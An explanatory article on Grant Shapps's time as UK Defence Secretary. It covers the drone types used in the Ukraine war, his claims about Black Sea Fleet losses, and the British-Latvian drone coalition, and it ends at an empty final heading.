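# Grant Shapps on drones in the Ukraine war and British drone aid to Ukraine

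## Shapps as Defence Secretary and the kinds of drone used in Ukraine

Grant Shapps is a British Conservative politician who was Secretary of State for Defence from 31 August 2023 to 5 July 2024, during the second and third years of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine. In those ten months, drones became a central part of British military aid to Ukraine. Shapps announced much of the drone aid, made Britain a joint leader of an international drone coalition, and argued that the war had changed how armies and navies fight.

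Shapps became Defence Secretary without a background in defence. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Grant Shapps*, lists him as Transport Secretary from 2019 to 2022, then Home Secretary for six days, then head of two departments covering business and energy. As Transport Secretary, he spoke by video to his Ukrainian counterpart, Oleksandr Kubrakov, on the morning of the invasion, 24 February 2022. Kubrakov was standing in a field outside Kyiv and did not know how much longer the city would last, Shapps (2024) told the House of Commons.

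### Four kinds of drone

A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard; British official papers usually call it an "uncrewed system". The government press release *UK to supply more than 10,000 drones to Ukraine*, which accompanied Shapps's visit to Kyiv in March 2024, lists first-person-view (FPV), one-way attack, surveillance and maritime drones. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, instead sorts the drones of this war into military, commercial and kamikaze. The British list leaves out ground robots, but Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, covers land as well as air and sea. Prices for all these machines are approximate because they depend heavily on what the buyer fits to them.

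An **FPV drone** is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that was first used by hobbyists for racing. The pilot steers it using live video from its camera and flies it, carrying explosives, into a vehicle or trench. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts the price at around $400, and the Kyiv Independent gives $350 for the cheapest radio-controlled models. A hit can cost more than this. According to RUSI's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024), which describes research at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, an FPV with a good chance of knocking out an armoured vehicle needs a better radio, a larger antenna, infrared sensors for night work and enough thrust to lift 5 kg of explosive. Radio-controlled models typically have a range of about ten kilometres, or less where hills or buildings block the signal.

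Radio is also the weak point, because a jammer can broadcast noise on the frequencies that carry commands to the drone and video back, until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. An engineer told GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* that Russian jammers mainly target the video, filling the pilot's screen with static without trying to take over the drone. Analogue video is easy to find and overpower because it occupies a wide band at fairly high power. Ukrainian units respond by moving to unusual frequencies and placing repeaters that relay the signal.

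A more thorough answer to jamming is to do without radio. Some FPVs unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, and jammers can't affect the signal inside it. The Lowy Institute's *Fibre-optic drones reshape Ukraine's technological war* describes their spread, most of which came after Shapps had left office. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, several times the price of a basic drone. Software can also get round jamming, since a drone that can recognise its target needs no link in the last seconds of its flight. The Conservative politician Tugendhat writes in *Drone Wars* that half the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 were meant to have some AI guidance, compared with less than one percent before.

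**One-way attack drones** are larger, look like small aeroplanes, and fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres to a fixed target such as a fuel depot. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which, as ThePrint notes, Russia uses under the name Geran-2. It is generally estimated to cost tens of thousands of dollars. Most follow a route that the crew loads before launch and check their position by satellite navigation, so jammers corrupt the navigation signal to make the drone drift off course. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* points out that fibre is no help over such distances. Russia controlled some of its Gerans through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals until Starlink shut those off in February 2026. Its engineers have since turned to mesh networks, in which data hops between modems, so a jammer has no single link to cut.

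Russian air defences stop far more of these drones than publicity about successful raids suggests. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* takes its 10% figure from RUSI. Drones that are shot down can still help Ukraine by drawing surface-to-air missiles, because Russia has been firing these missiles faster than it can make them.

**Surveillance drones** carry cameras and find targets for artillery and FPV pilots. They range from the DJI Mavic, a Chinese consumer model that costs a couple of thousand dollars and works within several kilometres of its operator, to fixed-wing military types such as the Ukrainian Leleka-100, which reach tens of kilometres and cost many times as much. An operator steers by radio or sets a route in advance. Jamming, missiles and other drones bring them down, and each loss matters more than the loss of an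 FPV because a surveillance drone is meant to return. RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all types a month at one stage of the war, and that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 km of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*.

A **sea drone** is a low, fast boat. In this war it usually carries explosives in its hull, and a distant operator steers it by camera over a satellite link. Published figures for the Ukrainian Magura suggest a range of several hundred kilometres and a price of a few hundred thousand dollars, which makes it the most expensive of the four kinds but far cheaper than a warship. Gunfire from ships and helicopters, booms across harbour mouths and loss of the satellite link can all stop sea drones. Some carry other weapons, and Tugendhat records that Maguras shot down two Russian Su-30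 fighters. A "maritime drone" in a British announcement may not be a weapon, since the equipment that Shapps described to the Commons for Ukraine's navy included drones that look for mines.

### Why Storm Shadow does not count

Storm Shadow is a British-French cruise missile launched from a crewed aircraft, which in Ukraine is a Su-24 according to Oryx (2023), a website that catalogues military equipment. A jet engine then carries it more than 250 km along a planned route. It could loosely be called a one-way attack drone because it has no crew and destroys itself on impact, but it is much faster than those drones, carries a far heavier warhead and costs many times more. Ukraine has had it only in limited numbers. It also seems to get through Russian defences more often than the drones do, although Ukrainian officers told RUSI that these defences often intercept over half of such missiles.

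The difference matters for judging Shapps because he tended to credit missiles and drones together. In February 2024 he told MPs that "our mighty Storm Shadows and our uncrewed sea systems" had helped Ukraine break through in the Black Sea. Two weeks later, while announcing drones, he said that "UK donated weapons" had helped lay waste to nearly 30% of the Russian fleet there. Both statements can be true, but neither separates what the drones did from what cruise missiles did, such as burning a ship in dry dock.

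### British aid in 2023, and how donors coordinate

Shapps took over a large military aid programme that had little to do with drones, although they would soon become its most prominent part. Six weeks before leaving office, his predecessor, Ben Wallace, told Parliament that Britain had spent £2.3 billion between April 2022 and March 2023 and was second only to the United States as a military donor (Wallace, 2023). His table of deliveries includes 200,000 artillery rounds, more than 12,000 anti-armour weapons and 14 tanks. Uncrewed aircraft appear once, in an entry of about 200 optical surveillance items. However, the table leaves out equipment that Britain and other donors bought through a joint fund.

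The National Audit Office found in its *Investigation into military support for Ukraine* (2024) that the Treasury had already formally approved £2.3 billion for 2023–24 in July 2023, the month before Shapps arrived. The money came from a central reserve, not the defence budget. The auditors also found that the ministry had been giving away less from its own stocks since 2023, which left purchases from industry, the source of drones. In their comparison of military donors up to April 2024, Britain ranked third, well behind Germany.

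Donors meet in the Ukraine Defence Contact Group, often called the Ramstein group after the American air base in Germany that hosted many of its meetings. Shapps first attended on 20 September 2023, with ministers and officials from nearly 50 countries. Chuter (2023) reported in *New UK defense chief pledges more air-defense, strike weapons for Kyiv* that he promised air defence, long-range strike weapons and tens of thousands of artillery shells. The reported pledges did not include drones by name. The United States led the group then. Germany and Britain have since taken over the chair, and their defence ministers hosted the meeting of 17 November 2026 (NATO, 2026).

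Countries make pledges through the group, while other bodies do the daily work. A British-led centre in Wiesbaden, Germany, matches Ukrainian requests to donors and oversees delivery. The International Fund for Ukraine, which Britain and Denmark set up in 2022, pools money so that several countries can buy together. By July 2024, Britain had contributed £500 million of the fund's £926 million.

Capability coalitions divide aid to Ukraine by type of equipment. One or two countries lead on a single need, such as ships or drones, and others contribute money, equipment or training. This lets Ukraine plan a whole capability with one set of partners, whereas separate gifts might arrive without spare parts or trained crews. Britain and Norway launched the maritime coalition in December 2023, and Britain and Latvia took on drones two months later. The number of members is only a rough guide to what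 a coalition delivers, and even the reported number can vary. Shapps said in January 2024 that over 20 nations had joined the maritime coalition, but in February he said a dozen had.

### The Lancaster House speech

In his speech *Defending Britain from a more dangerous world*, given at Lancaster House in London on 15 January 2024, Shapps argued that the era of the "peace dividend", when countries could cut their defences because no great power threatened them, had ended. He said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were arming and cooperating with one another, and that Britain might face several theatres of war at once within five years. He described this as a move "from a post-war to a pre-war world". Britain, he argued, should therefore strengthen its forces, including its nuclear forces, and persuade its allies to spend more on defence.

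Shapps called Ukraine the "test case" and said Vladimir Putin believed that the West lacked staying power. He argued that if Russia won, Putin would be tempted to go further, and governments elsewhere would conclude that they could outlast Western resistance. He repeated the point in February, telling MPs that other autocrats would be watching to see whether the West got bored and walked away. He defended the cost of aid to Ukraine as partly a payment towards deterring wars elsewhere.

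Dorman (2024), in *Are we heading for World War Three*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, found Shapps's language stark but his thinking in line with British strategy papers since 2015. Dorman thought Shapps was too optimistic about British forces, which were short of people and working ships, while higher defence spending remained an aspiration. Dorman also criticised Shapps for relying on nuclear deterrence while doubting that Iran and North Korea were rational enough for it to work.

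That second objection applies more widely than Dorman suggested. The test-case argument assumes that foreign leaders are calculating, and that they will study the outcome in Ukraine, weigh the West's resolve and adjust their plans. It is most plausible for China, which Shapps described as assessing whether the West would lose patience, and weakest for the two governments he called irrational. The claim may well be right, but in the speech Shapps asserted it without giving any case in which a state had attacked, or held back, because of what happened to a third country.

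### Statements from December 2023 to May 2024

- **11 December 2023:** launch of the maritime coalition with Norway.
- **26 December 2023:** comments on Russian naval losses, after a Ukrainian strike on the landing ship *Novocherkassk*.
- **15 January 2024:** the Lancaster House speech.
- **Mid-February 2024:** announcement in Brussels of the drone coalition with Latvia.
- **22 February 2024:** statement to the House of Commons on two years of full-scale war, on the day the ministry launched its own drone strategy.
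- **7 March 2024:** announcement in Kyiv of the enlarged drone package.
- **14 May 2024:** speech to a sea power conference in London.

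## How Ukraine drove back the Black Sea Fleet, and what Shapps claimed

When Russia invaded in February 2022, its Black Sea Fleet, based mainly at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, could sail off Odesa almost freely. Ukraine scuttled its only frigate in Mykolaiv as Russian troops approached. Two years later, most of the fleet's major ships were sheltering behind booms in Novorossiysk, a Russian port at the eastern end of the sea, and Ukrainian grain was leaving by ship again. Shapps repeatedly cited this reversal, often giving a percentage.

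### Missiles, sea drones and the move east

On 28 February 2022, before Ukraine had sunk any important ships, Turkey closed the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean to warships, as the 1936 Montreux Convention allows. Delanoë (2024), in *Russia’s Black Sea Fleet in the “Special Military Operation” in Ukraine*, a paper for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, points out that the closure helped Russia by keeping NATO warships out. But it also stopped Russia from replacing lost cruisers and large landing ships. Small missile boats can still arrive through inland waterways or come from Crimean shipyards.

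In April 2022 two Ukrainian Neptune missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*. According to the naval analyst H I Sutton in RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*, Neptunes and later Western Harpoon missiles then drove Russian ships away from the north-western coast, but these land-based missiles had limited range. Sea drones, which could go further, entered Sevastopol harbour in October 2022, and one hit the landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* outside Novorossiysk in the summer of 2023.

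A sea drone has this reach partly because it does not have to come back, so it can burn all its fuel on the outward trip. Without a crew to house, it can also be so small that a ship's radar struggles to detect it. Most sea drones fail, and RUSI puts the rate at about ten lost for each kill. At a few hundred thousand dollars apiece, that comes to a few million dollars per ship. Ukrainian military intelligence valued the *Sergei Kotov*, a patrol ship the drones destroyed, at $65 million.

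Missiles could reach ships that booms protected from drones. On 13 September 2023 they hit a dry dock in Sevastopol, and nine days later the fleet's headquarters. Russian ships now faced drones at sea and missiles in Crimean ports. By early October, satellite images showed the main missile-carrying surface ships in Novorossiysk, more than 300 km from the front, according to PLITKA's open-source investigation *The Novorossiysk Trap*. Failed attacks also helped, because the threat alone led the Russians to cut back patrols and reroute supply runs to Syria.

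### Six major losses

| Ship | Date | Where | Weapon credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Minsk*, landing ship | 13 September 2023 | Dry dock, Sevastopol | Cruise missiles, reportedly Storm Shadow |
| *Rostov-on-Don*, submarine | 13 September 2023 | Dry dock, Sevastopol | Storm Shadow |
| *Novocherkassk*, landing ship | 26 December 2023 | Port of Feodosia | Cruise missiles, probably Storm Shadow or its French version, SCALP |
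| *Ivanovets*, missile corvette | 1 February 2024 | Off western Crimea | Sea drones |
| *Caesar Kunikov*, landing ship | 14 February 2024 | At sea off Alupka, southern Crimea | Sea drones |
| *Sergei Kotov*, patrol ship | 5 March 2024 | At sea near the Kerch Strait | Sea drones (Magura V5) |

The missiles hit the three vessels lost in port, all in 2023, and the sea drones hit the three lost at sea, all in 2024.

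The evidence is better for some rows than for others. The British Ministry of Defence judged that missiles had "functionally destroyed" the *Minsk* and done "catastrophic damage" to the submarine, which would take years to repair, DW reported. RFE/RL's *Russia's Growing List Of Naval Losses* records that Russia admitted the hit on the *Novocherkassk*, but BlackSeaNews' *Database of Ukrainian Attacks on Russian Ships* lists the type of missile as only probable. British officials said drones had "almost certainly" sunk the *Ivanovets*, according to The Washington Times (2024). For the last two ships, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 14, 2024* (2024) and its report of 5 March drew on Ukrainian military intelligence, which published footage of the attack on the *Caesar Kunikov*. BlackSeaNews dates that ship's sinking to 24 February, which must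 be a mistake, since the footage came out ten days earlier.

### Shapps's claims, December 2023 to May 2024

On 11 December 2023, Shapps and his Norwegian counterpart launched the maritime coalition at Admiralty House in London. In *Defence Secretary Grant Shapps announces further maritime support to the Ukrainian Navy*, Shapps said that Ukraine had smashed Russian ships "through pioneering work of sea drones". The work was pioneering, but he overstated its results, because sea drones had not yet sunk a large warship. They had crippled the *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, which the Russians towed home, and had hit small landing craft in November. Missiles had sunk the *Moskva*, the biggest Russian loss he mentioned that day.

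The aid he announced with the coalition had little to do with the fleet's retreat. It consisted of 23 raiding craft, 20 Viking amphibious vehicles and help buying two Royal Navy minehunters, HMS *Grimsby* and HMS *Shoreham*, which became the *Chernihiv* and the *Cherkasy*. The two governments had planned the minehunter deal before the invasion. Minehunters would be useful against the drifting mines in the Black Sea, but Turkey has closed the straits to Ukrainian as well as Russian warships, and it confirmed in January 2024 that it would not let these two through. The raiding craft could reach the Black Sea, though RUSI judged that such small boats mattered only in the north-west.

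Two weeks later Ukrainian missiles destroyed the *Novocherkassk*. Shapps wrote on X that 20% of the Black Sea Fleet had been destroyed in four months, and that people who saw a stalemate in the war had missed this (Euromaidan Press, *UK Defense Minister*, 2023). In the same post, he said the new maritime coalition was helping to ensure Ukraine would win at sea (Ukrinform, *UK Defence Secretary*).

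On 22 February 2024, Shapps gave the Commons a larger but more carefully worded figure, saying Ukraine had "destroyed or damaged about 30%" of the fleet. He added later in the statement that Russia had lost seven surface ships and a submarine. On 24 March, after a missile attack on the landing ships *Yamal* and *Azov* in Sevastopol, he declared in a post that the fleet was "functionally inactive" and confined to port. Ukrainska Pravda's *UK says Russia forced to constrain its fleet to port* reproduced the post.

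On 14 May Shapps said the surviving Russian ships were cowering out of reach of Ukraine's "ghost fleet of missiles and drones" (Council on Geostrategy, *First Sea Lord's Sea Power Conference 2024*, 2024). Eight days later, in *London Defence Conference 2024 Defence Secretary keynote*, Shapps (2024) spoke of a "ghost army of surface drones", alongside long-range weapons, and called Ukraine "dominant in the Black Sea". Both speeches featured drones, but his two boldest claims, in December and March, had followed missile strikes on ships in harbour.

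### Thirty percent of what?

Shapps gave no fleet total with his percentages. In early February 2024, Ukraine's General Staff said its forces had "disabled" 24 ships and one submarine, about a third of the 74 combat ships that its communications office said the fleet had before the war (Mazurenko, 2024, *Ukraine has disabled a third of Russian Black Sea Fleet's ships*). Kyiv Post, covering the same announcement, put the starting total at 80, of which only 30 to 35 were offensive units such as large landing ships.

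Shapps's 30% would mean 22 to 24 vessels destroyed or damaged, depending on which fleet total is used. Oleniak reports in *Ukraine accelerates destruction of Russian ships in Black Sea* that British intelligence had counted 26 by June 2024. So Shapps's February figure holds up if it includes damaged vessels as well as destroyed ones.

The table does not support Shapps's December claim that a fifth of the fleet was destroyed between late August and Boxing Day. A fifth is about 15 ships, and the table lists three large vessels for those months. The Maritime Executive's *UK Intelligence Confirms Removal of Black Sea Fleet's Commander* (2024) also put the loss at about one-fifth, but over the whole tenure of Admiral Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded the fleet for well over a year.

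Shapps's government contradicted him within a month. On 26 January 2024 one minister told the House of Lords that Ukraine had destroyed 15% of the fleet's vessels, and a second, from Shapps's department, said "more than 15%" (Hansard (2024)). They seem to have meant losses over the whole war, and losses over two years cannot be smaller than losses over the four months Shapps described. Most likely, Shapps or whoever briefed him had a figure for ships destroyed or damaged and left out "or damaged".

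The number of ships Russia had lost outright depends on what counts as a ship. Shapps's count of seven surface vessels and a submarine would be about a tenth of the fleet. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Warships reported damaged or destroyed by Ukraine absent from Russia's Navy Day* (2024) similarly reports more than 20 warships attacked and at least seven destroyed as of July 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence, in a written answer to Parliament, estimated that Russia had lost 23 naval vessels "of all classes", which covers small boats as well as captured and abandoned vessels.

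Later counts have stayed close to Shapps's 30%. His successor, Healey (2024), told MPs in October 2024 that 26 vessels had been destroyed or damaged (*Defence Secretary oral statement on war in Ukraine*). A month later British intelligence put the share at over 25% of major warships (Kyiv Post, 2024). UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine has significantly degraded Russian Black Sea Fleet* quotes its count after three years of war as "at least 24" vessels. *A sinking fleet*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives about 30% destroyed or seriously damaged as of early 2026. These counts use different definitions, so small differences between them mean little.

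The number of ships is also a poor measure of what the fleet can do. Chatham House found that most of the ships Ukraine hit were either very old or very limited in capability. Of 21 damaged or destroyed combat vessels of corvette size or larger, only the *Moskva* could have projected power far overseas.

### Was the fleet "functionally inactive"?

James Heappey, Britain's armed forces minister, had made a similar claim before Shapps. He told a conference in Warsaw in October 2023 that the fleet had suffered a "functional defeat" because it had dispersed to ports from which it could not affect Ukraine. Sidharth Kaushal, a sea power specialist, disagreed in RUSI's *Russia has 'clearly lost its control' over the Black Sea*. He noted that much of the fleet had also moved to Novorossiysk the previous winter and then returned to Sevastopol, and argued that Heappey would be right only once the move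 had proved permanent.

Three years later, Novorossiysk is still the fleet's main base, so Heappey's argument has passed the test Kaushal set. A weaker part of the argument, which Kaushal's reply did not address, was that ships in Novorossiysk cannot affect Ukraine. The fleet's frigates, submarines and newer corvettes carry the Kalibr, a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,500 km, and Kyiv is less than 1,000 km away. Whether the fleet was inactive therefore depends on which of its jobs is meant.

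Russian patrols of the western Black Sea had largely stopped. In February 2024 the British defence ministry assessed that Ukraine had forced the fleet to shift its main operating areas east (Euronews, 2024). In *The Changing Military Balance in the Black Sea*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Frolova and Yakymiak (2026) estimate that Russia can now operate freely in about a quarter of the contested sea, mostly a strip some 25 km wide along the Caucasus coast. Frolova is a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister and Yakymiak a retired Ukrainian naval captain, and their percentages are hard to check, but British analysts describe the same retreat. Shapps went further than this when he called Ukraine "dominant". In November 2024 British intelligence said that the Ukrainian navy had been unable to operate conventionally in the Black Sea throughout the war. Naval writers call what Ukraine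 achieved sea denial, meaning that it kept the enemy from using the water without gaining free use of it for its own warships.

**Blockading ports.** Shapps was right about this too. Russia never formally declared a blockade, but it had what Chatham House calls a "blockade-in-being", which worked because merchant ships feared the navy might stop them. A United Nations deal let grain ships through from July 2022 until Russia pulled out a year later. Ukraine then opened its own corridor, which ran close along the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria. Both are NATO members, so an attack on shipping in their waters could have started a much larger war.

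Trade through the corridor grew quickly. Ministers told the Lords that 300 ships had carried 10 million tonnes through it by the end of December 2023. By 22 February Shapps was citing 19 million tonnes, including 13.4 million tonnes of farm produce. NPR's *Ukraine’s military says it sank a Russian landing ship* (2024) reported that month that Ukrainian authorities put grain exports at pre-war levels, and Chatham House later found that grain transits matched or exceeded pre-war totals. Russia still attacked the ports, and Healey told MPs in October 2024 that Odesa remained a target.

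Chatham House counted five of the fleet's 11 medium landing ships that Ukraine had destroyed or badly damaged, and Frolova and Yakymiak now put seven of twelve out of action. The threat of a landing had faded long before these losses. Delanoë explains that in 2022 Russia shelved its apparent plan to land near Odesa, when its army failed to advance along the coast and Ukraine mined the approaches. The losses mainly reduced Russia's transport capacity. The ships had carried equipment to its troops in southern Ukraine, and they ferried holidaymakers and their cars when drone attacks closed the Crimean bridge.

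Shapps's claim was wrong about the fleet's ability to fire cruise missiles, and his department had said as much before he made it. After the Sevastopol strikes of September 2023, the department judged in an intelligence update that the fleet could still carry out its main wartime missions (Forces News' *Russia's Black Sea Fleet remains capable despite damaging Ukrainian attacks, MOD warns*). In February 2024, weeks before his post, another update referred to Russia's "continued ability to strike Ukraine". The retreat did cause some difficulty because ships still had to reload their Kalibr missiles in Sevastopol, Ukrainian officials told Newsweek.

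Delanoë makes the strongest case against Shapps's claim, in a paper that appeared a month before Shapps's post. He argues that the fleet had adapted and was playing a greater role than at the start of the war. Its tasks had grown to include guarding the Crimean bridge and the gas pipelines to Turkey, and hunting sea drones. But Ukrainian attacks had forced most of these extra duties on the fleet, and spending more time protecting itself did not make it stronger. Delanoë also praised the Project 22160 patrol boats as drone hunters, but within weeks sea drones sank one of them, the *Sergei Kotov*.

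### The fleet in 2026

Frolova and Yakymiak call the fleet "functionally useless", which is close to Shapps's phrase, but they estimate that it has lost only a quarter of its capacity for long-range missile strikes and nearly 40% of its anti-ship missile capability. They also call the present balance temporary and expect Russia to rebuild with smaller ships.

Since they wrote, Ukraine has attacked the missile carriers in Novorossiysk. PLITKA lists four strikes on the port between March and August 2026, and damage to both of the fleet's remaining frigates. Radio Svoboda's *Після удару по Новоросійську* estimated that the August attack had removed a third of the fleet's missile potential. After another strike on 9 September, Advance.hr's *Ruska Crnomorska flota u remontnoj zamci?* (2026) described what the Ukrainian navy calls a "repair trap". Novorossiysk cannot handle every major repair,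 and a ship in one of the better-equipped Crimean yards would be stuck for weeks within reach of Ukrainian missiles. Satellite images show scorched decks near the launchers, but not whether the systems inside still work.

The Black Sea Fleet still had seven or eight vessels able to fire Kalibr missiles when Ukraine attacked Novorossiysk on 12 August, by Axe's (2026) count in *The Battered Russian Black Sea Fleet*. On 19 August a corvette fired eight Kalibrs, one of which got through and hit an aircraft plant in Kyiv. Axe also reports that up to three warships fired 22 more on 20 November, in a barrage that struck power plants and bridges. A Ukrainian navy spokesman said that the November sortie was the first in half a year and that only the submarines had needed to leave base, since the surface ships had fired from the harbour, "as always" (BlackSeaNews, *Росія вперше за пів року вивела свої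 кораблі в Чорне море*). Shapps was therefore right that Ukraine had penned the fleet into port, but wrong to treat it as inactive there.

### How much credit belongs to British weapons

Shapps gave Storm Shadow a large share of the credit, which it deserves for Sevastopol, where it wrecked the submarine, reportedly wrecked the *Minsk*, and struck the fleet's headquarters. In other cases the British share is harder to isolate, partly because the French SCALP is essentially the same weapon and Ukraine fires both from the same aircraft. After the March 2024 attack on Sevastopol, open-source analysts pointed to Storm Shadow, while Russian military bloggers named Neptunes, decoys and drones. A source in Ukraine's General Staff, quoted in Mind.ua's *British Defense Minister declares Russia's "functional defeat" in the Black Sea*, divided the credit among Storm Shadow, SCALP, the Neptune and better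 intelligence.

Shapps also called the "uncrewed sea systems" "our" in February, but Ukraine's own agencies built up and ran the sea drone campaign. Military intelligence ran the Maguras, and the security service ran a type called the Sea Baby. Britain was putting money into maritime drones by then, but the accounts of the loss of the *Ivanovets*, the *Caesar Kunikov* and the *Sergei Kotov* do not credit any British boat.

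In May Shapps went further and said he knew "for a fact" that the gift of Storm Shadow had enabled Ukraine to reclaim the Black Sea and restart grain exports. But Neptune and Harpoon missiles had cleared the north-west in 2022, and the first ships left Odesa through the new corridor in August 2023, a month before the strikes on Sevastopol. Storm Shadow contributed by making Sevastopol too dangerous as a base, which kept Russian warships far from a route Ukraine had already opened.

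## The British drone package and the coalition with Latvia

Britain had to buy most of the drones it gave to Ukraine. Ministers therefore had to find the money, choose manufacturers and wait for the drones to be built, so months passed between an announcement and a delivery. The biggest orders came after Shapps left office.

### From £200 million to £325 million

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the first pledge in Kyiv on 12 January 2024, promising £2.5 billion in military aid for the financial year beginning that April. This included at least £200 million for thousands of surveillance, long-range strike and sea drones. Most of the drones would come from British factories, according to the UK government's *PM in Kyiv*. The government added FPV drones, which Sunak had not listed, on 15 February. Its *UK to supply thousands of drones* named a competition to make cheap FPVs as the first project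 the £200 million would fund.

On 7 March Shapps went to Kyiv and raised the sum to £325 million. The money would provide Ukraine with more than 10,000 drones during 2024. Most would be FPVs, 1,000 would be one-way attack drones developed in Britain, and the rest would be surveillance and sea drones. More than £100 million would go to maritime equipment. In *UK to supply more than 10,000 drones to Ukraine*, Shapps promised that the drones would go "straight from the factory floor to the frontline".

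The National Audit Office found that formal Treasury approval can come months after a prime minister announces a sum for Ukraine, and that it took ten months for 2023–24. Sunak raised the 2024–25 total to £3 billion in April 2024, but in July the new Labour chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the reserve she inherited was too small to cover half of it. She then provided the full amount. Some of the aid Shapps had announced therefore had no secure funding until after he left office, although the auditors do not say whether that included the drones.

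### What £325 million buys

£325 million for 10,000 drones is an average of £32,500 each. The coalition that Britain leads with Latvia later ordered 30,000 FPVs for £45 million, or £1,500 each. In a written answer in May 2025, Maria Eagle, a defence minister, said the ministry had bought over 30,000 FPVs for about £35 million, or less than £1,200 each (Parallel Parliament, *Unmanned Air Systems*, 2025). She may have been describing part of the same order.

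The mix of equipment can explain a twentyfold difference, which is too large to be the result of hard bargaining. If the package contained exactly 10,000 drones and 1,000 of them were one-way attack drones, at most 9,000 were FPVs. At £1,500 each, those would cost £13.5 million, about 4% of the money. Subtracting that and £100 million for maritime equipment leaves more than £200 million for the one-way attack and surveillance drones. Even if surveillance drones took half of that, each one-way attack drone would cost about £100,000, well above the usual estimates for a Shahed. The budget probably also covered development, launchers, control stations and spare parts.

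Most of the 10,000 drones are therefore FPVs, but long-range and maritime equipment accounts for nearly all of the £325 million. A government can raise the count at little extra cost by buying more FPVs, so the number of drones is a poor measure of the value of British aid unless ministers also say which kinds they sent.

### Latvia's coalition

Latvia proposed the drone coalition, and its members formally established it on 14 February 2024, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone Coalition*. Ukraine's defence minister, Rustem Umerov, announced it and several other coalitions the same day at a meeting of the Contact Group, Euromaidan Press reported. Shapps announced a day later that Britain would be joint leader.

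Shapps told MPs the following week that the coalition would "scale up and streamline" the West's supply of FPVs, support a school for Ukrainian operators and a test range, and develop AI drone swarms. Latvia also wanted more drone production in the West and a Western supply chain for drone parts, so that manufacturers would have a safe source. The test range went to Latvia, which also agreed with Ukraine to train Ukrainian pilots there.

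Britain took charge of the common fund and the joint purchases. The fund was officially established on 10 July 2024, five days after Shapps left office. The coalition had 17 members by January 2025 and 20 by July 2025, after Belgium and Turkey joined. Existing members must approve each new one. The members include Ukraine but not the United States.

The coalition's common fund is small. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Latvia's path to becoming Europe's drone powerhouse* reports that the Netherlands, Britain, Latvia, New Zealand and Sweden started it with pledges of over €45 million. By May 2025 it had reached about €180 million, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone Coalition expands and gets stronger* (2025). Britain had contributed £15 million by January 2025, about a fifth of the fund at the time.

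Official announcements often give sums much larger than the common fund, such as the €1.8 billion for 2024 in the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone coalition for Ukraine has provided drone support* (2024) or the €2.75 billion planned for 2025. These totals cover all members' spending on drones for Ukraine, including investment in Ukrainian factories. The common fund stood at €83 million when Latvia published the 2024 total, less than 5% of that amount. Most of the money therefore went through national programmes, some of which would surely have existed without a coalition.

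### How the coalition buys

Members pay into the common fund, and Britain and Latvia invite bids from companies in any Contact Group country. Experts from the member states read the applications and interview the more promising companies to check that they can deliver on time and in quantity. The coalition then buys small test batches and awards the large contracts to makers whose drones pass. Janes (2024) described this approach when bidding opened for the first tender on 3 June 2024.

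The figures for that tender come from *Latvian-UK led Drone Coalition to deliver 30 000 drones to Ukraine* (2025), and those for a later contest come from *Latvian company wins 24 million euro international Drone Coalition procurement* (2025), both published by the Latvian Ministry of Defence.

| Stage | FPV tender, June 2024 to January 2025 | Contest for self-guiding drones, decided July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
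| Applications | 265 | 163 |
| Companies at interview | 30 | 31 |
| Companies tested in Latvia | 15 | 14 |
| Companies tested in Ukraine | None reported | 6 |
| Winners | 5 | 1 |
| Value of contracts | About €54 million | About €24 million |

Shapps's successor, John Healey, and the Latvian defence minister, Andris Sprūds, announced the FPV contracts on 9 January 2025. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Latvia and Sweden paid for the 30,000 drones, according to the UK government's *30,000 new drones for Ukraine in boost to European security* (2025). Two Latvian companies got orders for around 12,000 of them at about €1,400 per drone, while the other three winners' prices averaged just over €2,000.

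Latvia benefited from the coalition. It paid €5 million into the fund in 2024, its companies won €17 million of the first contracts, and a Latvian company was the only winner of the later contest. The last round of that contest took place in Ukraine, where five of the six remaining companies failed, so a home advantage from the tests in Latvia seems unlikely to explain the result. The ministry gave no reasons for the failures. Resilience Media's *Western-built Drones Can’t Deal With Electronic Warfare. One Latvian Drone Manufacturer Could* attributes them to jamming, which is plausible, since the coalition was looking for drones that could guide themselves.

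The result weakens one of the arguments for the British plan. Shapps's department had said in February 2024 that the competition would use "the strength of Western industry". Companies from dozens of countries could apply, but only one met the standard. The coalition had meanwhile opened its tenders to Ukrainian companies. *International Drone Coalition accumulates over €2 billion from partner countries* (Artemchuk, 2025) reported that the coalition had selected almost 20 of them in a round for advanced FPVs and interceptors, which are drones that shoot down other drones. The contest for self-guiding drones ended with a single Latvian winner, so the Ukrainian companies had probably only reached the testing stage or were in the interceptor part of the tender.

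The process was also slow. The contracts came seven months after the FPV tender opened, and ministers expected the last of the 30,000 drones in August 2025, a year and a half after Shapps announced the competition. Careful testing takes time and seems to have been necessary, but Russian jamming was changing throughout. Any FPVs Britain delivered during 2024 must have come almost entirely from its own contracts.

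### Did the 10,000 drones arrive?

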